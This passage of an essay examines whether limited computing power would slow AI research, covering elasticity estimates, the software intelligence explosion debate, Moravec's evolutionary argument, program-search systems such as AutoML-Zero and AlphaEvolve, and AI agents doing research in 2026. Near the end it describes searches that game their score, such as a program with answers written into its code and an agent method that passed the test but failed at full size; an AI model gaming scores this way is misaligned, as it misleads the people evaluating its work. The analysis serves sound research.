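| 2 | 9 | 25 | 3.6 | 90 |
| 3 | 27 | 125 | 2.2 | 270 |
| 5 | 243 | 3,125 | 0.8 | 2,430 |

After five years, the company has 243 times as much research computing, but not enough for even one full-size experiment. It could still learn as much as before if its researchers had become better at extrapolating from smaller experiments. To match what they once learned from ten full-size tests, they would have to get reliable answers from experiments one-thirteenth the size of the biggest run.

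The rates in the example are realistic for the industry as a whole. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, the number of full-size experiments the world could run falls by 17 to 34 percent a year.

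Individual companies can do better for a while. Anthropic's spending on research and training grew nearly fivefold in a year, and each dollar bought more computing. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 while its research spending rose, so it could temporarily afford more frontier-size experiments. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to need more training compute again. Training compute at the frontier therefore doesn't grow at a steady rate, and a company that pauses this growth regains some of its capacity for experiments.

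AI companies also have to divide their chips between experiments and customers. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and the computing that served paying customers cost $2.4 billion, so each dollar of that computing brought in almost $7. The company says customer demand consistently exceeded the computing it had. A manager who assigns a chip to research may therefore give up several times the chip's rent in revenue, although the customers it would have served probably pay less than the average. When AI products succeed, experiments cost more in lost revenue, even if chips get cheaper.

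### One set of data and two opposite answers

How much a shortage of experiments slows research depends on whether researchers can make up for it with better ideas and more careful designs. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. (Anthropic enters the data only in 2022 and DeepSeek in 2023.) They used the relation between relative prices and the mix of inputs that follows from the production function. Written with logarithms, it is a straight line:

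log(C/L) = constant + σ × log(w/p)

C is research computing, L is the number of staff, w is the wage, p is the price of computing, and the slope σ is the elasticity of substitution. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that its share of their spending grew. The estimated slope was 2.58, which means computing and researchers are good substitutes.

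Whitfill and Wu's other specification counts frontier-scale experiments instead of raw computing. If T is the compute of the biggest training run, a company can afford C/T such experiments, each at a price of p × T. Putting these into the relation gives

log(C/L) = constant + σ × log(w/p) + (1 − σ) × log(T)

This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions. Spending shifted toward computing even though the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies that could easily replace experiments with researchers would have shifted their spending toward researchers.

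Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. With a margin of two standard errors on either side, using the larger ones that Whitfill and Wu report, the first estimate lies between about 1.3 and 3.9, and the second is below about 0.7. But the standard errors are themselves unreliable because the data cover only four companies. The results table also gives 27 observations, while the years listed for the four companies add up to 25.

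The data on research computing are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures, so they assumed, from one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always spent a third as much on research computing as on training. This fixes the number of frontier experiments at the same value every year. Once training compute is taken into account, only headcount can vary on the left side of the second equation. The estimate of −0.10 therefore reflects how headcount moved with wages and chip prices, not whether companies ran more or fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed.

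The ratio may well have changed. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development computing as on final training runs, while Whitfill and Wu's ratio implies a third as much. If the ratio had been nine in every year, the error would affect only the constant in the equations, not the elasticity. If it rose over the decade, both elasticity estimates are wrong, and nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

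Other inputs are also partly guesswork. The headcounts include people who do no research. Reliable wage data exist only for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI up to 2018, so Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps from job advertisements and salary websites. They also had to guess which chips each company used. They say it is "not obvious" which specification is correct. The raw-computing version has better data, but adding training compute to the equation completely changed the slope, which should not have happened if that version were right.

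### Would a million AI researchers run out of chips?

Most people who argue about this elasticity want to know what would happen if AI systems took over AI research while the number of chips stayed about the same. Each improvement in algorithms would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would find further improvements. If progress then kept accelerating without new hardware, that would be what some writers call a software intelligence explosion.

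Whitfill and Wu worked out when this could happen in their model. If the elasticity is above 1, research only has to pay off well enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If the elasticity is below 1, the shortage of computing limits the speed of research. Progress can then keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that progress would accelerate even with a fixed staff of human researchers, which they find implausible.

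Writers at Epoch AI argued that limited computing power would probably stop the acceleration. In a passage that Forethought quotes, they conceded that nobody had a good estimate of how easily one input can replace another in AI research, but said that substitution is often hard in other industries. They cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labor and capital in American manufacturing. At that elasticity, with equal weights on labor and computing, unlimited AI researchers would make progress five or six times as fast as before. They thought any software explosion would end before algorithms had become even ten times as efficient.

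Tom Davidson of Forethought answered that AI research differs from manufacturing. Researchers need computing only to run experiments. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability on the same chips. A car factory gets no such gain, because designing a better car does not give it more machines.

A skeptic can reply that the useful experiments are those near the frontier, and that better algorithms don't let researchers run more of them. An algorithm that doubles what researchers can do with a given amount of computing also doubles what the biggest training run can do. The ratio between the two stays the same, so Whitfill and Wu's second specification ignores algorithmic progress when it counts experiments.

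Davidson replied that researchers might be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He also saw no slowdown in algorithmic progress. He argued that there should already have been one if frontier experiments were the bottleneck, because the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing over the previous ten years.

The historical answer is his best one. If the elasticity is near zero, research can go no faster than the scarcer input allows, so a large fall in the number of possible frontier experiments should have slowed progress noticeably. But this applies only if those experiments were already the scarcer input. A laboratory with spare chips and few researchers could lose half its possible frontier experiments without slowing down, then suffer badly from the next halving. We also know little about the speed of algorithmic progress in any single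 year, so a modest slowdown could have escaped notice.

Davidson also found it hard to believe the limits that low elasticities imply on how much extra researchers could speed up progress. Unlimited researchers of the highest possible ability could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, and improve every piece of software in the laboratory. He thought it implausible that this would speed up progress less than tenfold, and doubted that the speed-up would be less than thirtyfold. That points to an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. His argument rests on intuition and conversations with researchers, and he accepted that a skeptic could insist on a low limit.

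Even within Davidson's range, the exact value matters a lot once the number of researchers has grown far enough. The table uses the production function with equal weights and a fixed amount of computing.

| Increase in research labor | Speed of research, elasticity 0.83 | Speed of research, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 316 |

Davidson concluded that a lack of computing power would probably not prevent an explosion in its early stages but could well stop it later. He gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) would grow 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Because he thought an explosion on that scale was less likely than not, he wasn't sure how much he disagreed with Epoch AI. The two sides differ more about how long progress would accelerate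 than about whether computing power would eventually limit it.

The spending figures give some support to the skeptical side. If a company divides its budget in the most productive way, and doubling every input doubles research effort, then an input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which effort rises when that input grows by 1 percent. If computing takes two-thirds of the budget and researchers take the rest, doubling only the number of researchers raises effort by just 26 percent or so.

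Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill used this reasoning in 2025, taking computing's share of the research budget to be about two-thirds. Some of their estimates of the returns to AI research had been above the level at which progress keeps accelerating on its own, and others below it. Holding computing fixed cut each estimate to a third of its value, which put them all below that level. Their calculation assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, so it shows that computing can prevent an explosion without being a hard bottleneck. It also assumes that today's budget shares would still apply after AI systems had changed how laboratories work.

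### The missing experiment

Ho and Whitfill thought that statistics on a few companies could not settle the dispute, and called for direct experiments. They suggested giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much they discovered. They also suggested testing how often methods that work in small models also work in large ones, and measuring how much progress comes from better data instead of better algorithms. They recognized that a test at frontier scale needs more computing power than all but a few companies have.

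Gundlach and colleagues, and Patel and Han, have since made progress on the last two questions by studying scale and training data. No one seems to have run the randomized trial yet. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described the existing evidence on substitution as inconclusive and listed such a trial among the data they wanted from AI companies. They called it expensive and suggested using AI agents in place of human researchers. Companies could also ask their managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both, which would be even cheaper.

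The managers' answers would be opinions, and probably too rough to reveal the elasticity, because low and high elasticities predict similar gains from a single doubling. But managers might be able to say whether one kind of doubling would help much more than the other, which would show which input was scarcer at the time.

Cunningham and three other colleagues ran a related test in July 2026. They gave AI agents increasing budgets to spend on speeding up the training of a small language model, and the agents found little more after the first few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1 percent. The agents' budget covered both their own running costs and their experiments, so the result doesn't show which of the two limited them. It also comes from a single run.

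### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to calculate whether AI now improves AI research enough for progress to accelerate without more chips or people. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. A threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency corresponds to about seven points on this index.

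Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. Cunningham and colleagues infer that, because ideas get harder to find, effort must triple each time efficiency triples to keep progress steady. If a seven-point gain in ability were enough to triple research effort, progress would continue at that pace with no other help. That is about 15 percent more research effort per point, and anything higher would make progress accelerate.

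They estimated the actual gain at 9 percent per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds to 9 percent per point.

The 9 percent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and helping people speeds up only the part of research that people do. If people account for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in their productivity speeds up research overall by about 59 percent, or less than 3 percent per point. But the 9 percent is an average since early 2025, and recent models may contribute more per point than earlier ones did.

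The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that change alone, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the estimated 9 percent would be enough for acceleration. So we can't tell from this calculation, with any confidence, whether the threshold has been met.

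Cunningham and Whitfill said much the same in a note published by METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. They called the calculation a very loose first draft. They considered several possible bottlenecks, including experiments, training compute and data, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so a long and rapid acceleration remained possible.

### If computing grows more slowly

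Falling prices now account for only a small part of the growth in research computing. Computing power per dollar has recently improved about 1.3-fold a year, so a company that wants to triple its research computing each year must spend 2.3 times as much each year. Starting from the $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024, five years of this growth would raise annual spending to about $330 billion.

Companies can also increase their computing power by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but only for a while. Suppose a company has a tenth of the world's AI computing power and increases it fivefold a year while the world total grows 3.3-fold. The company would own all of it in about five and a half years. Epoch AI notes that for the present growth to continue after such a point, the world would have to build AI hardware even faster, when yearly investment is already approaching $1 trillion.

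In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the efficiency of algorithms grows in the long run in proportion to research effort, and the growth of effort is an average of the growth of each input, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose computing for research has a two-thirds share and its growth slows from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, while the number of researchers still triples. Efficiency would then grow about 1.9-fold a year instead of threefold, and a hundredfold improvement would take a little over seven years instead of about four.

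The fall would be gradual, since researchers would keep the computing they already had. If researchers and experiments are poor substitutes for each other, progress would eventually slow further, because computing would matter more as it became scarcer. Slower growth in training compute would also hold back the models directly, whatever happened to algorithms. Whitfill and two colleagues at METR have treated such a slowdown as a reason to expect advanced AI later. Both their forecast and the calculation here assume that AI does not begin to do most of the research itself, as it would in a software explosion.

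### Moravec's fixed target

The newer writers agree with Moravec that computing power helps to set the pace of AI, but he assumed that AI needed a fixed amount of it. In his 1998 model, the price of computing halved every year and the wait was about 20 years. If the amount needed had grown by 50 percent a year, the wait would have been 48 years. If it had doubled every year, cheaper computing would never have caught up.

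Moravec based his model's computing requirement on the brain, so it stayed fixed, whereas the computation used to train the largest models grows because companies choose to make them larger. He was right that falling prices remove the limit on any experiment of fixed size, as they did for the plain digit-reading networks that once needed ten years of training. If human-level AI also takes some fixed amount of computation, developers will eventually be able to afford many experiments at that scale, whatever the largest models of the day require. Until then, a company that competes by building the largest model will be able to run few of the experiments it most wants to run.

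Companies might also respond to scarcity by looking for different ideas. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, a modern form of Moravec's floor claim, in which a model's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by either that compute or the quality of its algorithms, whichever is smaller. If both are 10, ability is 100, and raising the quality to 1,000 changes nothing until compute grows too. Developers would then have no reason to look for better algorithms before they have more compute, and could not confirm that any they found worked.

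But past algorithms may have favored large models partly because researchers expected computing to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small models, which they could test often and with little computing power. A long slowdown in computing would therefore help settle the question. If algorithms kept improving at the old pace during the slowdown, that would mean frontier-scale experiments were never as necessary as they are on the newer view.

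## Can computing power find algorithms by search alone?

In most AI research, people think of the ideas and computers test them. If computers could generate the ideas too, it would matter much less that nobody knows how to write an intelligent program. Moravec thought evolution had shown that blind trial and error can succeed, since it produced human intelligence in, by his estimate, no more than 10¹⁸ trials.

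### From evolution to engineering

Moravec had made a broader version of this argument in 1978. He thought that evolution and technology advance in essentially the same way, by trying many possibilities, selecting the best and combining the successes, but that technology moves faster because people exchange information and can predict some results without a trial. He concluded that if something has evolved, designing something equally good is "not an impossibly difficult task". That may be true in the long run, but it doesn't show how long the design would take. Flies evolved hundreds of millions of years ago, and engineers still can't build a machine that flies, feeds and reproduces as a fly does.

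In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy read Moravec as recommending neural networks because animals have them. He called that argument fallacious, since "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". This does not count against Moravec's optimism, because it implies that engineers can build things evolution could never reach. Moravec needs the converse, that engineers can also reach whatever evolution did. McCarthy also noted that most of the two billion years of evolution had apparently gone into very simple organisms, perhaps single cells that had not yet evolved sex. This helps Moravec's case, because AI researchers can skip that stage.

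Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments. The first is that intelligence can't be extremely hard to design if evolution, a blind process, produced it. This assumes that engineers are good at finding clever solutions, and the better they are, the less they need evolution's example. The second is that people could run an artificial evolution on fast enough computers. This requires much less insight from the engineers, but enough computing power to match what evolution did.

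### The computation behind 10¹⁸ trials

Moravec did not tell Hanson how he arrived at 10¹⁸. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of insects alive today at 10¹⁹, ten times his figure, so he must have left out most animals. They also cite computer scientist Eric Baum's very rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have existed, which is at least a trillion times Moravec's figure.

The number of trials also leaves out how much computation each one takes. Suppose a trial simulates one year in the life of an animal with a million neurons, slightly more than a honeybee has. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per simulated second, so one trial takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Moravec's 10¹⁸ trials would then take 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, over 600 million times Epoch AI's higher estimate for training GPT-4o.

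Shulman and Bostrom estimated the total by counting neurons. They assumed that each of the world's insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, and multiplied the insect total by ten to allow for all other animals, which gave 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. They estimated that simulating a billion years of this nervous activity in one year would take a computer running at between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, depending mainly on how much detail the simulation of each neuron needs.

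The lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range seems to contain an arithmetic error. Their least demanding neuron model needs about 1 FLOP/s per neuron, so running 10²⁵ neurons a billion times faster than in nature would take 10³⁴ FLOP/s, a thousand times the stated figure. Over a year, that is 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, close to the median of 10⁴¹ that Cotra later used for evolution. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. If speeds kept growing tenfold every 6.7 years, the rate Shulman and Bostrom gave for ordinary computers, the fastest machine would reach 10³⁴ FLOP/s about 120 years later.

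Engineers could avoid much of this work. Much of evolution's selection was for things other than intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Engineers could select for intelligence alone and set a series of gradually harder tests. Shulman and Bostrom thought such improvements might reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, but had no basis for choosing among these figures, so we can't use their argument to predict when computers will be fast enough. A reduction of 10⁵ would bring the lower total down to 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, still 60 billion times the higher estimate for GPT-4o. With a reduction of 10²⁵, one H800 chip at a quarter of its peak speed could finish in about two minutes.

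These figures also exclude the animals' environment. Evolution took place in a real environment, while engineers have to simulate one or build robot bodies, and physical trials would be far too slow. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the simulation would need to resemble nature closely. They thought an artificial environment might even work better if its designers made it reward abstract reasoning and problem-solving. But the designers would have to know how to make such an environment.

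### Could evolution have been lucky?

If intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone who wondered about its origins would still live on a planet where it had evolved, and would find a fossil record that led to intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. Because of it, we may learn little from our own existence about how likely evolution was to produce us. If the odds were that low, a perfect simulation of the early Earth would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence, and the computation for one planet would be far too low an estimate of the computation needed.

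Philosophers disagree about how to allow for this. According to the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random sample from all observers of our kind. Every such observer has evolved, whether intelligence evolves on most planets or hardly any, so our existence favors neither possibility. The self-indication assumption adds that we should favor theories on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, there should be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us, so the odds in favor of this theory over its rival rise by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

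The self-indication assumption would save Moravec's argument, but it has a serious drawback. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it would outweigh almost any evidence. Even if all other evidence favored the lucky accident by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted the assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolution had not needed such luck.

Moravec's essays of the 1970s contain better evidence because they discuss animals outside our ancestry. We would find intelligence among our ancestors however unlikely it was to evolve, but this selection effect does not apply to octopuses. Moravec described a film in which an octopus faces a lobster in a fishbowl sealed with a cork. After many failed attempts, the octopus grips the bowl with three arms, pulls out the cork with another and eats the lobster. Our last common ancestor with the octopus was a tiny wormlike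 creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and ravens, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make and use tools. Complex learning and memory therefore evolved several times, which would be surprising if they required extraordinary luck.

But all these animals inherited nervous systems from their common ancestors, so comparing them can't reveal whether neurons arose by great luck. No other living species has reached human intelligence, either. The brains of octopuses and crows may work in ways that evolution couldn't extend much further, just as chess programs do not grow into general intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the evolutionary record rules out many ways in which intelligence might have been hard to evolve, and so gives Moravec some support. But unless we accept the self-indication assumption, the record is still compatible with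 intelligence being extremely hard to evolve.

### Searching for learning programs

Computer searches for new algorithms test Moravec's idea more directly. In neural architecture search, a program assembles networks from components, trains them and keeps those that perform best. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) cite several comparisons in which advanced search methods often did only slightly better than random choice. They explain that researchers had filled the search space with good solutions by using sophisticated layers designed by experts. If one arrangement in a hundred is good enough, a hundred random choices will include at least one good arrangement 63 percent of the time. A clever search can add little because the experts had already done most of the searching when they chose the layers.

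Real and colleagues tried to remove that help. They built candidate programs from 65 basic operations, such as multiplying a list of numbers by a single number, and excluded derivatives and all concepts from machine learning. Each program had one part to set up its memory, another to make predictions and a third to change the memory after receiving the right answer. The search started with empty programs. In each cycle it typically picked ten programs at random, copied the best, made a random change to the copy and deleted the oldest program in the population. A change might insert an instruction, remove one or alter a number.

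Good programs were extremely rare in this space. Even for fitting a simple linear relationship, only about one random program in 10 million beat the standard hand-written method. Evolutionary search was five times as efficient as random search at finding such programs, and its advantage grew on harder tasks.

In one experiment, the evolutionary search rediscovered a two-layer neural network together with backpropagation. But the team had made this much easier by allowing only the operations that such a network needs and fixing the length of each part to match a known solution. To get a program that could learn, the team also had to use many tasks, as many as 100, that each needed different weights. When each program faced only one task, the winner had the right weights written into its code and learned nothing.

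The team's main experiment removed those restrictions and ran 10,000 processes for five days, or about 137 years of work for one processor core. Real and colleagues report that each core tests 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, so one such run would test between 9 trillion and 43 trillion programs, at most 1/23,000 of Moravec's 10¹⁸. Each test also took a fraction of a millisecond instead of a lifetime.

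In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a hand-designed two-layer network. The best evolved program told two kinds of small picture apart with 84.1 percent accuracy, compared with 82.2 percent for the hand-designed network. The comparison was fair because the team used as much computing to tune the hand-designed network as to find and tune the evolved program. The evolved program added noise to its inputs and combined the weights from successive training steps, much as some human designs do.

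A smaller experiment is especially relevant to McCarthy's doubts. The team started with a working network and gave it only 80 training examples. In 8 of 30 runs, the search found a way of injecting noise that resembles dropout, one of the later ideas that Karpathy added to LeCun's 1989 network. It never did so in 30 runs with 800 examples. Random variation can therefore produce a useful technique that took people decades to think of, and can do so under the conditions where the technique helps.

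Still, people already knew these techniques. eeNews Europe's *evolving machine learning algorithms from scratch* quotes the researchers as saying, "We have yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms". They expected better results as hardware and search methods improved. The search space could not represent convolution, so no search within it could have found AlexNet. People also had to study the winning programs by hand before they could adapt them to new tasks. For example, a program might calculate a setting from unrelated numbers that happened to give a good value, and someone had to notice this and replace the calculation with an adjustable setting.

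### A learning rule found by computer

Researchers made more progress with reinforcement learning. In 2020, Oh, Hessel and colleagues called it an open question whether a computer could find alternatives to the field's fundamental concepts (*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*). Two years later, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* reported that searches with little built-in structure had not yet outperformed rules designed by people. The researchers narrowed their own search by keeping a mathematical framework that guarantees certain good behavior and letting the computer find only one function within it. They then studied that function and used what they learned to write a simpler formula.

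At Google DeepMind, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) gave the computer much more freedom. They represented the learning rule as a neural network, which started with random settings and so gave useless instructions at first. Hundreds of agents, each playing its own game, used this rule to learn. The search program then calculated how to change the rule so that the agents would do better, and repeated the process. This is more efficient than random mutation because the calculation shows how to adjust the rule to improve it, as backpropagation does for an ordinary network.

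The rule found by searching on 57 Atari games also trained agents well in kinds of games that were not part of the search. In the team's own tests, it matched or outperformed the best existing rules on several difficult benchmarks, and it improved when the team added more varied games to the search. This is the clearest case so far in which more computing and more environments produced a better learning method without anyone working it out first. It is less clear which features of such a search matter. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) complained in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had hardly compared the different approaches.

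### AlphaEvolve

In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues replaced random changes with ones that language models suggest. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, keeps a collection of programs. Language models rewrite some of the better ones, a scoring program tests the new versions, and the best go back into the collection. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system also keeps the collection varied so that the search does not concentrate too early on one kind of program.

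Multiplying two four-by-four tables of numbers takes 64 multiplications by the schoolbook method, and mathematicians had already found ways to use fewer. DAIR.AI's summary of *AlphaEvolve* reports that the system found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Anyone can check such a method by algebra, without trusting Google.

AlphaEvolve relies on more than computing power, because its language models have learned from an enormous amount of code and mathematics that people wrote. That knowledge can greatly reduce the number of tests the search needs. If one in a million random changes improves a program, but one in a hundred of a language model's suggestions does, the search needs 10,000 times fewer tests. This reduction matters most when each test requires a lot of computing power.

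Other groups can run similar searches. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. The two systems had different computing budgets, so the comparison does not show which one searches better.

The table lists what people supplied in each kind of search.

| Search | Starting material | What the computer could change | Score |
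|---|---|---|---|
| Neural architecture search | layers designed by experts | how the layers fit together | accuracy after training |
| AutoML-Zero, main experiment | empty programs, 65 basic operations | all the instructions | accuracy on small picture-sorting tasks |
| Reinforcement-learning rule | a network with random settings | how agents learn from experience | rewards in games |
| AlphaEvolve | a working program and a description of the problem | the program's code | a scoring program, usually written by the user |

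From AutoML-Zero to AlphaEvolve, the computer did more of the inventing, but people always chose how to score the results. With AlphaEvolve, choosing the score can be a large part of the work. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* tells users to provide working code and measures of what would make it better. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the program that scores the results to fitness in natural selection. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. They often did not know exactly what they wanted until they saw the first results.

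### AI agents as researchers in 2026

An AI agent built on a language model can do more of a researcher's job than AlphaEvolve does. It can form a hypothesis, write the code for an experiment, run it, read the results and decide what to try next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives the company's own measurements of how well its Claude models do this.

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

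A more open-ended project concerned whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the performance gap each method recovered between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. If those two scored 60 and 80, for example, a method that scored 70 would recover 50 percent of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

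The agents designed all the experiments themselves, which is strong evidence that computing power can now produce many of the ideas needed to reach a stated goal. But they worked ten times as many hours as the two people did, if each person worked forty. Anthropic's researchers also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size the company sells.

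Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals. It has tried to measure progress using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took an unproductive direction. It showed several models only the work up to that point and asked each what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 did better than the researcher 51 percent of the time, and the best of April 2026 did better 64 percent of the time. This shows improvement, but a score of 50 percent would not mean that a model matched the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when they had chosen badly. The results also rely on the judgment of one of Anthropic's own models.

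OpenAI made a similar claim in September. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities.

An independent study had less encouraging results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. The study covered only two cases, and these researchers may have preferred their own way of answering the questions. Still, their judgment is closer than a score fixed in advance to how real research is evaluated.

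Anthropic replies to such doubts that great new ideas, such as the Transformer, arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On this view, agents can greatly speed up research even if people keep choosing the questions. If choosing takes 5 percent of researchers' time and agents make everything else instantaneous, research could go at most 20 times as fast, unless the shortage of computing for experiments slowed it first. Even that speedup would depend on people having the rare large ideas, the kind McCarthy thought were missing.

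### Who writes the score?

Search by computer works best when a computer can score each attempt quickly and accurately. One H800 GPU running at a quarter of its peak speed takes almost five days to complete an experiment of 10²⁰ FLOP. In that time, a single processor core could test between 800 million and 4 billion AutoML-Zero programs. If a method's value can be seen only in a large language model, blind search is infeasible, and the search depends on the judgment of whoever picks the few candidates to test.

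A score that takes little computing to measure doesn't guarantee success either. Cunningham and three colleagues set agents to speed up a model's training, but the agents soon found few further improvements, even though a computer could measure each one. A search can also find something that scores well but isn't what people wanted. The AutoML-Zero program with the answers written into its code scored well on its single task, and Anthropic's agents found a method that worked much better on the test than on full-size models. In both cases, people had to notice that the high score was misleading.

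Engineers who want to evolve intelligence must decide what to reward. Evolution never faced this problem, because animals survived or died without anyone defining success. Hardware optimists can point out that one simple score has already proved very general. Developers train language models mainly to predict the next piece of text, which a computer can check automatically, and through this training the models acquired many abilities that nobody had programmed. If a few scores like that are enough, people need far less insight than McCarthy supposed. But people still had to find this score and a network that could make good use of it.

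The choice of a research question is much harder to score because the question's value may become clear only years later, when other people use the answer. Moravec's solution was to let robot buyers decide. A market provides a score that nobody has to design, but each result takes months or years, and the market mostly rewards what people already know they want.

In a better test, agents would choose their own questions, and independent researchers would say which results they would build on, without knowing which papers came from agents. If the researchers chose the agents' work as often as people's, and agents with more computing power chose better questions, computing power would be supplying the kind of ideas McCarthy expected only from people.
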